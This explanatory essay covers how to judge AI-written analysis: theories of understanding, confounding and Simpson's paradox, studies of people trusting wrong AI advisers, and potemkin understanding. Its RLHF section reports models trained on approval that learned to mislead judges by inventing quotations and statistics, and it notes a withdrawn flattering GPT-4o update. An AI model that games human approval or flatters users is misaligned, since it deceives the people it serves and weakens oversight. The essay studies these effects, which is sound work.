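# Telling fluency from understanding, and correlation from causation, in AI-generated analysis

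## Fluency, understanding, correlation and causation: what the terms mean

Language models are AI systems trained to predict text and, usually, trained further on feedback about their answers. People use them to summarise studies, analyse data and draft reports, and many of these texts assert that one thing causes another. The texts tend to be fluent (smooth, orderly and confident), and just as fluent when they are wrong. The most troublesome errors are plausible ones, which a competent reader is unlikely to notice from the text alone.

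Consider an invented but ordinary case. A manager gives a language model the company's personnel records, asks why people leave, and gets this back:

> Employees who work from home two days a week are 30% less likely to resign within a year. Working from home removes much of the strain of commuting, and employees under less strain feel more attached to their employer. Extending the policy to all staff would therefore reduce turnover.

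Nothing in the paragraph looks odd, and it may be right. Alternatively, the company may grant remote days mainly to senior staff, who seldom resign whether or not they work remotely. The manager needs to find out whether the claim is true, and whether the model analyzed how seniority, commuting and resignations are related in these records or only wrote the kind of paragraph that usually follows such a question. These are separate questions, since a model can repeat a correct sentence from a management article without using the records, and a careful analysis of bad records can reach a false conclusion. In practice, readers cannot check every claim, so they judge how far to trust whatever produced it.

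### Understanding

Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, but beyond that they disagree. AI researchers don't agree either. "There's definitely no consensus," Keyon Vafa, a data scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette in *Does AI understand?* (2025).

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort the competing views using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and returns the entry that matches the question. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. The formula can do worse because it leaves out air friction,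 which affects real measurements.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on every fact about the two programs but disagree about which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, arguing that test performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because the formula captures something about how the distances come about, and regards the test score as indirect evidence at best.

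Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having certain internal properties, such as a representation whose structure matches that of the subject. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP stores pairs of numbers. One problem with the account is that nobody has settled which internal properties count. The methods for finding them in a large neural network also work only under limited conditions and can mislead. Moreover, a system can have a representation and fail to use it. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and we might well hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

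On an ability-based account, understanding means being able to do certain things. Such an account need not favour LOOK-UP, because EQUATION can answer questions that LOOK-UP cannot. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" A user of the formula can change g to about 1.6, its value on the Moon, and learn that the object would fall 3.2 metres in two seconds instead of 19.6. The table has no value of g to change. It does include the effect of air, which the formula leaves out, but that effect is mixed in with everything else, so a user of the table cannot find out what would happen without air.

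Ability-based accounts are weakest when they infer a broader ability from a finite set of answers. EQUATION's good results in a vacuum might justify crediting it with some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects where there is no air. Test scores can also overstate ability. Chen and colleagues note that even the best models overfit to common benchmarks and then struggle when the test data changes slightly.

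Philosophers were arguing about look-up tables well before language models existed. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined an English speaker in a room who follows a rule book to answer Chinese questions correctly in Chinese without understanding a word. He concluded that no program is by itself sufficient for thinking. Critics responded at once, and the journal printed 27 commentaries alongside the paper, according to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and looks up a fitting reply at each turn. Such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", he argued, even though it converses well.

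Block's machine is awkward for the ability-based account in a way that LOOK-UP is not, because its table has no gaps and no question within the hour would expose it. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour and holds that its inner workings are irrelevant. This dispute matters less for real systems, because nobody can build a table that large, and a tester who keeps asking new questions has a fair chance of finding one that an actual table doesn't cover.

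What does carry over to real systems is the difference between evidence of understanding and understanding itself. On a model-based account a benchmark score can only ever be evidence, and indirect evidence at that. On an ability-based account performance is what understanding consists in, though even there researchers usually treat a score as a sign of some broader ability. Chen and colleagues illustrate the risk with the bar exam. A law student's high score is good evidence of legal understanding because, in people, it plausibly reflects relevant knowledge and experience as well as skill at exams. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10%. It had no legal experience behind it, and the exam may not have measured in the model the capacity to handle new cases that it measures in a student. Two people who dispute whether GPT-4 "understands law" may have no disagreement about the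 score at all. (Some philosophers add further conditions, about a system's history or about conscious experience, which would give them still more room to talk past each other.)

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that people who rely on AI systems eventually have to ask whether a system understands, and not just whether it works. In their example, a model proposes an intriguing diagnosis to a doctor with a perplexing case. She might find that the model scored 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but a model can reach that score while relying on shortcuts that will fail her patient. She might instead check its record on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the causes of the disease, and she consulted the model to find those out. She therefore has to ask whether the model's answers depend on the same factors that the disease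 depends on, which amounts to asking whether it understands. The argument is strongest for unusual cases like hers. For a routine task done thousands of times on similar material, a good record may be enough.

### Correlation and causation

Two things are correlated when they vary together, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other. Causation concerns what would happen to one if someone changed the other. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes the two. P(Y given X) is the probability of Y among cases where X holds. P(Y given do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone set X from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, describes this as the difference between seeing and doing.

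The manager's records contain the first quantity, the resignation rate among employees who have remote days. The decision to extend the policy depends on the second, the resignation rate if the company gave remote days to people who do not have them now. The model's paragraph starts with the first and ends with the second, with only the word "therefore" to connect them.

On this approach, X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines an ideal intervention as one that fixes X so that it no longer depends on its other causes. The same encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out two long-standing objections to theories of this kind. One is that they are circular, because manipulating X means causing X to change. The other is that they tie causation too closely to what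 humans can manipulate. The circularity does little harm to someone who already has a notion of cause and wants to know how to test a causal claim. The definition also doesn't require a human to intervene, since an earthquake or a lottery can set X as well as an experimenter can.

Correlation can mislead us about causation in a few recognisable ways. One is through a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. People who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache, because a night of drinking leads to both. Among people who drank the same amount, the link disappears.

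A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. For example, birth control pills affect the risk of thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition, in two ways. They lower it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk, but they also raise it through a chemical in the blood. An analyst who compares only women with the same pregnancy status leaves out the protective effect and will think the pill is more dangerous overall than it is.

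A collider is a common effect of two things. Looking only at cases that share the effect can create a correlation between unrelated causes. In Pearl's example, someone tosses two coins many times and discards every result that contains no tail. In the remaining results, the second coin always shows tails when the first shows heads, but only half the time when the first shows tails. Discarding results created this correlation, since neither coin influenced the other.

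Selection bias is a misleading pattern that arises because of which cases entered the data, often through a collider. For example, a visitor to a seaside town may notice that the restaurants with the best views serve the worst food. Restaurants with bad food and no view soon close, so the surviving restaurants with bad food tend to have good views.

"Control for everything available" is bad advice for a human analyst or a machine, because comparing like with like corrects for a confounder but distorts the result when the variable held constant is a mediator or a collider. In the manager's case, seniority is a likely confounder, so the analysis should compare employees of the same rank. Commuting strain is a mediator by the paragraph's own account, so comparing only equally strained employees would hide the benefit the policy is meant to have.

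Randomisation removes confounding. If a lottery decides who gets remote days, the assignment does not depend on seniority, ambition, health or anything else, including factors nobody thought to record. Other influences on resignations will then be about equally common in both groups, and P(Y given X) will equal P(Y given do(X)). Small groups can still differ by chance, and a lottery does not prevent selection bias if certain people later drop out of the data.

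### One table, two answers

Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) | 340 of 400 recovered (85%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 recovered (50%) | 45 of 100 recovered (45%) |
| All cases | 290 of 500 recovered (58%) | 385 of 500 recovered (77%) |

Overall, treated patients did much worse than untreated patients, at 58% against 77%. Yet they did 5 points better among both the mild cases and the severe cases. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951.

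The arithmetic behind it is simple. Doctors in this hospital gave the treatment mostly to severe cases, who recover less often whatever anyone does. Of the treated patients 80% were severe, against 20% of the untreated. Each pooled figure is an average of the two recovery rates above it, weighted by that mix:

- Treated: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%
- Untreated: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% = 77%

Severity is a confounder here, since it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. To find the effect of the treatment, the analyst gives both groups the mix found among all 1,000 patients, which is half mild and half severe:

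- Treated: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%
- Untreated: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 45% = 65%

In symbols, the pooled figure weights each level z of severity by P(z given X), and the adjusted figure weights it by P(z) alone:

P(Y given do(X)) = the sum, over all levels z, of P(Y given X and z) × P(z)

The formula is valid only if severity is not an effect of the treatment and holding severity constant blocks every path between treatment and recovery that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Pearl named this the back-door criterion. If it holds, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points. A randomised trial on the same patients would show recovery rates of about 70% with treatment and 65% without, because assigning treatment by coin toss would make roughly half of each group severe cases without any adjustment.

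Suppose the same numbers came from a different study. The patients arrived in much the same condition, a coin toss decided who got the treatment, and a nurse recorded severity a week later. The treatment itself made cases more likely to become severe, which happened to 80% of treated patients and 20% of the others. Severity is now a mediator, so the pooled row gives the right answer, which is that the treatment lowers recovery from 77% to 58%. Within each level of severity, the recovery rate is still 5 points higher for treated patients. But the treatment also moves 60 patients in every 100 from the mild group to the severe one, where a treated patient's chance of recovery is 40 points lower. That shift lowers overall recovery by 24 points, and adding back the 5-point gain leaves the 19-point loss in the bottom row.

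A doctor should use the treatment in the first story and withhold it in the second. Both stories have the same table, so she can't use it to work out which one is true. Ten times as many patients would give her the same percentages with smaller margins of error. She needs a fact about the hospital, such as when the nurse filled in the severity column. Pearl shows more generally that either of these causal structures can generate any data that the other can.

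Knowing whether a variable came before the treatment helps an analyst decide whether to adjust for it, but it is not always enough. Pearl also describes a variable that may well precede the treatment but should still not be adjusted for, because it is a collider. Two hidden causes both affect it, and one of them also affects the treatment while the other affects the outcome. Adjusting for more variables does not steadily bring the analyst closer to the truth either. In Pearl's example, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, but they get lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parental income. Without causal knowledge, an analyst has no principled way to decide when to stop adding variables, so one who prefers a particular conclusion can stop when the results show it.

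Reversals also occur in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, while within every age group the share was larger in China. It also gives a case in which splitting the data misleads. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, yet the average fell among students at every level of school grades. This happened because grade inflation moved the best students in each grade band into the band above. Looking only within the bands would wrongly suggest that students were getting worse.

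Researchers disagree about why such reversals seem impossible. Pearl thinks that people read the percentages causally without noticing. On a causal reading, the reversal really is impossible, because an action that raises the chance of recovery in every group must raise it overall, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the groups. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, object that the same surprise arises with red and blue marbles in two bags, where no causation is involved, and they attribute it to difficulty with ratios. When they surveyed university students, only 12% recognised that the ratios in the subgroups do not determine the overall ratio. The evidence has not settled which explanation is right. If Pearl is even partly right, an AI-written report can mislead without making a causal claim, because readers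 who see 58% next to 77% will infer a cause.

### Looking again, or changing something

Fluency relates to understanding much as correlation relates to causation. Among people, fluency is a fairly dependable sign of understanding. Someone who talks clearly about thrombosis has usually studied it, and studying it produced both the knowledge and the clear talk. A language model learns from text to produce text, and it can pick up an expert's manner without the knowledge that normally accompanies it. Rereading the manager's paragraph therefore does little to show whether the model understands, just as collecting another thousand personnel records of the same kind does little to show whether a correlation is causal. An intervention is more informative, and Queloz and Beckmann describe two that researchers have carried out on language models.

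Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's leading answer was visual disturbances, which is the right symptom to check for if one suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Two explanations fit that answer equally well. The wording of the question might have led directly to the answer, or it might have led first to the diagnosis and then to its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed a feature (a pattern of activity inside the network) that corresponds to preeclampsia, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. So the diagnosis helped produce the original answer.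 The result covers a single prompt, and Queloz and Beckmann take it to justify trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

The other intervention needed no access to the inside of the model. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early and small language model, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and it did so reliably. But in the training data, certain actors' names were associated with favourable reviews and others with unfavourable ones. Replacing a name from one group with a name from the other often flipped the model's verdict, which should have stayed the same because the reviewer's opinion of the film had not changed. Counting correct verdicts on ordinary reviews would not have revealed this fault.

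The cause of a bad result on such a test can still be unclear. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Rai and colleagues on models that failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When the researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. The models already had the competence, but it had too little influence on their output.

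The manager can investigate both questions by intervening. To find out what produced the paragraph, the manager can shuffle the remote-work column to break its link with resignations, then ask the model again. If the new output still contains the 30% figure, that figure did not come from the records. To find out whether remote days keep people in their jobs, the manager can assign next year's remote days by lottery and record who leaves.

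## How readers judge confident AI answers that are wrong

Few readers of an AI-written analysis run tests like these on it. When they decide how much to believe, they often have little to judge by except how well it reads.

### How much fluency tells a reader

People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to process, a finding that *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) traces to Reber and Schwarz (1999). *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes a related habit of judging an automated system as more competent the more articulate it seems.

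Judging a report by how easily it reads is sensible as long as readability goes along with quality. A clear report on staff turnover used to take an analyst several days, and an analyst who didn't know the subject would usually reveal it by misusing a term or leaving a gap in the argument. Economists would call the clear report a costly signal, which separates good authors from bad ones because bad authors can't easily produce it. A language model can easily produce clear prose for any claim.

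Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right and that 95% of the right ones read fluently. How much a reader can learn from fluency then depends on what share of the wrong answers also read fluently.

| Out of 1,000 answers | If 40% of wrong answers are fluent | If 90% of wrong answers are fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Right and fluent | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong and fluent | 80 | 180 |
| Chance that a fluent answer is right | 760 of 840 (90%) | 760 of 940 (81%) |
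| Chance that a clumsy answer is right | 40 of 160 (25%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

Before considering style, the reader should be 80% confident that the answer is right. In the middle column, fluency halves the risk of error, from 20% to about 10%. In the right-hand column, it lowers the risk by about one point. A reader who formed habits under the first set of conditions and keeps them under the second will expect one fluent answer in ten to be wrong, when the true figure is nearly one in five. A more accurate model deserves more trust because fewer of its answers are wrong, but its fluency is still almost no help in identifying the wrong ones.

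*Beyond "Made with AI"* describes an experiment in which 81 participants rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true statements 5.78. The difference could easily be chance, and the sample is too small to show that readers couldn't tell the two apart at all. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* points out that high ratings for false statements can also mean that readers are generous with everything. A researcher has to compare how the same kind of reader treats right and wrong answers to distinguish generosity from a failure to discriminate.

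### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made that comparison in four experiments. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to choose which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size. The psychology students in the first three experiments got about half the questions right.

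Participants then discussed five of their answers with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for, true or false, and told it to be as persuasive as possible. Over the first four conversations, it built up a record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer.

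| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the correct answers? | Switched, if adviser had been always right | Switched, if right half the time | Switched, if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: model (97 other students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
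| 4: model (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation became only somewhat warier of an adviser that kept getting things wrong. In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and about 40% would have switched answers by chance. After seeing the adviser get all four earlier questions wrong, 61% still switched. They had noticed the failures, and rated their likelihood of following this adviser's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

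Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Jones and colleagues ran the first two experiments at different times, so in Experiment 3 they assigned feedback at random, and they found the same result. (The gap between 38% and 48% in that experiment is small enough to be chance.) They also made the adviser's task harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so every switch was a mistake.

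That makes the 67% in the third row rather troubling. Those students had properly used feedback to learn that the adviser was reliable. The first time the adviser was wrong, two thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Feedback lets readers learn how often an adviser has been right, but readers who rely on that record are vulnerable whenever the adviser is wrong.

Another 217 students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer, with no argument. Only 17% switched, against 42% of those who had a conversation, so conversation made wrong answers far more convincing. A good record also made the one-line message more persuasive, so Jones and colleagues suspect that participants treated the record as a simple cue rather than building trust through conversation.

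In Experiment 4, some advisers were other participants working under the same instructions. Across all conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The model was already ahead in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. A record of four correct answers then helped the model a great deal but barely helped the humans. One possible reason is that the humans often couldn't explain even a correct answer. When arguing for the truth, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Of the people who had talked to the model, 94% guessed that it was an AI.

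Reliance on the model also started high. When participants disagreed with the model in the first conversation, they came to accept its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers, this rose only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. A good record did seem to make the adviser more persuasive in a fairer comparison that accounted for how often it was arguing for the correct answer, but Jones and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. They interpret the results as showing that people mostly begin by trusting a model and have to lose that trust.

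Readers do have some ability to resist false answers, however. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not affect the comparison, and found that models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The gap was about 1 point for participants who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident, but people usually consult a model when they are unsure. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

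Students in Experiment 3 resisted false claims more often than true ones in the early conversations without feedback, yet by the last conversation they trusted the always-wrong adviser no less than the always-right one. They seem to have rejected particular claims without concluding that the source was bad. Knowing the subject, or at least claiming to, did not protect people, but enjoying effortful thought did so modestly.

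These numbers measure how persuasive a wrong answer can be under conditions fairly favourable to the persuader, not how often people believe one in ordinary use. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy, and defending a falsehood on instruction differs from making an honest mistake. Jones and colleagues think a model might be even more convincing when its errors are inadvertent.

### Training on approval

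A model may also learn to be persuasive without any such instruction. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the language model can earn a higher score by sounding right.

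To test this, Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training raised the approval rate by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Among wrong answers, the share that people accepted rose sharply:

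- Story questions, with a reward model trained for the task: from 41% to 65%
- Story questions, with a general reward model: from 47% to 70%
- Programs: from 30% to 48%

With the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the story answers, worse than chance. The judges used the full three minutes before and after training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer might argue for A and then switch to B. Afterwards, it kept to one line of argument and invented quotations and statistics that looked relevant. Its programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests the judges wrote.

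Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the other reward. On the story questions, judges often chose "unsure", because this training had not encouraged the model to write a convincing explanation. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, since both versions of the training used the same basic method.

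*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on the conclusion people drew from the original paper, that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The three researchers examined the code and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to fewer than 500. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. Because the language model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, persuasiveness was the main thing left to reward.

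Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other reward model or the programming task, where the cuts were milder. Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real judges can't read everything either. That is true of many judges, but the paper had not mentioned the restrictions.

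The increase in accepted errors is real, but it was measured in unusual models. It supports a narrower claim, that training on approval favours plausible errors when whoever gives the approval cannot see the evidence. It is unclear how often commercial training meets that condition. Chandna and colleagues accept that this incentive exists, and say it has misled people where companies trained models on users' reactions.

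Flattery is a related and better-documented effect. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters favour answers that match a user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes makes models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering. Jones and colleagues found that advisers who opened with flattery were more likely to win. Their study did not assign flattery at random, so this is a correlation, and advisers may have flattered people who already seemed receptive.

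### When explanations help

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations protect readers from wrong answers by giving them reasoning to check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers picked questions so that six of those answers were right and four were wrong. Four groups of 20 students each received a different kind of help.

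| Shown with the model's answer | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The model's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The model's explanations helped students, and only those who saw them beat the model's own 60% accuracy. Of their 24-point gain, 16 points came from following the model's right answers more often and 8 from correcting its wrong ones more often. Even these students failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

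Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy from about 25% to between 53% and 61%, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. Students who read the explanations corrected only 16% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, but with 20 people in each group the difference may be due to chance.

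In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a given amount. Each participant saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also got an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Only the neutral explanations led people to follow the model significantly more often, and the extremely persuasive style may have put some people off. In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

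The tasks differ in how easily a reader can find a fault in the model's explanation. An LSAT question includes everything the reader needs, so if the explanation contains a bad step, the reader can find it by checking the passage. A table of facts about a student does not include the final grade. A model can argue reasonably that someone who studies ten hours a week will pass, and the student may still fail, even though the explanation contains no mistake. The visual puzzles fall somewhere in between, because all the evidence is there but the reader has to translate words back into shapes, a difficulty that Cohen and colleagues also suggest.

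This account fits the results, but no experiment has tested it on its own. The studies also used different models and participants, and Cohen's students earned money for each correct answer while Marusich's participants received a fixed fee. A lack of feedback can't be why explanations failed in the prediction task, where participants learned the outcome after every case. People place a good deal of trust in a model that is right 70% of the time, but its record doesn't help them spot the 30% of answers that are wrong.

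The manager's paragraph about remote work resembles the student records more than the logic questions. Its account of commuting strain is coherent, but a reader can't tell from the paragraph alone, however carefully they study it, whether it is true of this company.

An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer each visual puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing a model's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the model's answer and was 49% with the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when it explains its answers, and that longer explanations raise their confidence even when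 the added length doesn't improve accuracy.

### Illusions of understanding and epistemia

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can give scientists "illusions of understanding". Researchers may believe that they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, that they are exploring every possible hypothesis rather than only those that suit the tools, or that the tools have no point of view. The rise in confidence among Cohen's 27 students is consistent with the first illusion, but the evidence is weak because the students rated their confidence in an answer and nobody asked them to explain the puzzle. The other two illusions concern how a whole field chooses its questions, which experiments on individual readers can't test.

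Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. The experiments without feedback support part of this, since participants relied on a fluent adviser regardless of its track record. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar among people who evaluated several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and missed well-written errors. They also confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so task density may not have been the cause.

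Taken strictly, epistemia would also imply that people stop evaluating claims, but the evidence indicates that they still do when they have a basis for judging them. Marusich's participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, especially when they saw no explanation. In Jones's experiments, people who were confident and correct were harder to persuade of a falsehood.

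## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

One way to judge a model is to question it, as a teacher questions a student. A student who can explain what a haiku is has probably grasped the idea, so the teacher doesn't test them with hundreds of poems. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined whether this shortcut also works for language models.

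In the first example, GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. Shown those words again, it correctly answered that they didn't rhyme. Even a person who can't write verse would be unlikely to offer two words as a rhyme if they could explain the scheme and hear that the words didn't rhyme.

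Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model has it when it gives the answers that would show understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

The formal argument starts with X, the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept. For haikus, X contains possible definitions as well as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation f labels each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people hold, including f* and the usual misunderstandings.

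Exams for people work because F_h is small and orderly. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner can therefore look for a keystone set, a minimal set of questions that only someone with the correct interpretation would answer correctly. In symbols, S is a keystone set if any f in F_h that matches f* on every item in S must be f* itself.

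Here is an invented example with two human misunderstandings and one that only a model has.

| Item | Correct (f*) | Person who expects 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5-8-5 poem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A 4-6-4 poem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If people have only these two misunderstandings, the definition alone is a keystone, because any person who accepts it also gets the other three items right. The model accepts the definition but misjudges the last poem. Adding the two middle items to the exam would not expose this mistake.

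A short exam can't establish much unless the possible misunderstandings are limited. Twenty yes-or-no items allow 2²⁰ interpretations of a concept, about a million. Ten correct answers still leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and only one of those gives the right answers to the other ten items. A ten-question exam can work for people because they hold only a handful of the million possible interpretations.

Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone exam is valid for models if F_l is the same as F_h, though it is enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways humans can't, a perfect score no longer rules out a misunderstanding. It still predicts good scores on similar questions, but people usually want to use models for other tasks. Only experiments can establish whether models do misunderstand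 in these ways.

### Defining, recognising, writing and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined each concept and then had to use it in three ways:

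- **Classification:** deciding whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems, games written by economics PhD students and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generation:** writing an example that also meets extra conditions, such as including a particular word or giving a player a particular payoff.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it.

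The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. On concepts they had defined correctly, their failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

The 0.55 for classification is double the models' actual error rate of 27.5%. The researchers doubled it so that random guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. There is a reasonable case for doubling. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, it will get about half of its guesses wrong, so doubling its errors recovers the share it didn't know. But the doubled figure makes the result look worse to anyone who reads it as an error rate, and it makes classification look like the hardest task when it had the fewest errors. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

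Halving the classification figures and averaging over the seven models gives these error rates for each subject:

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
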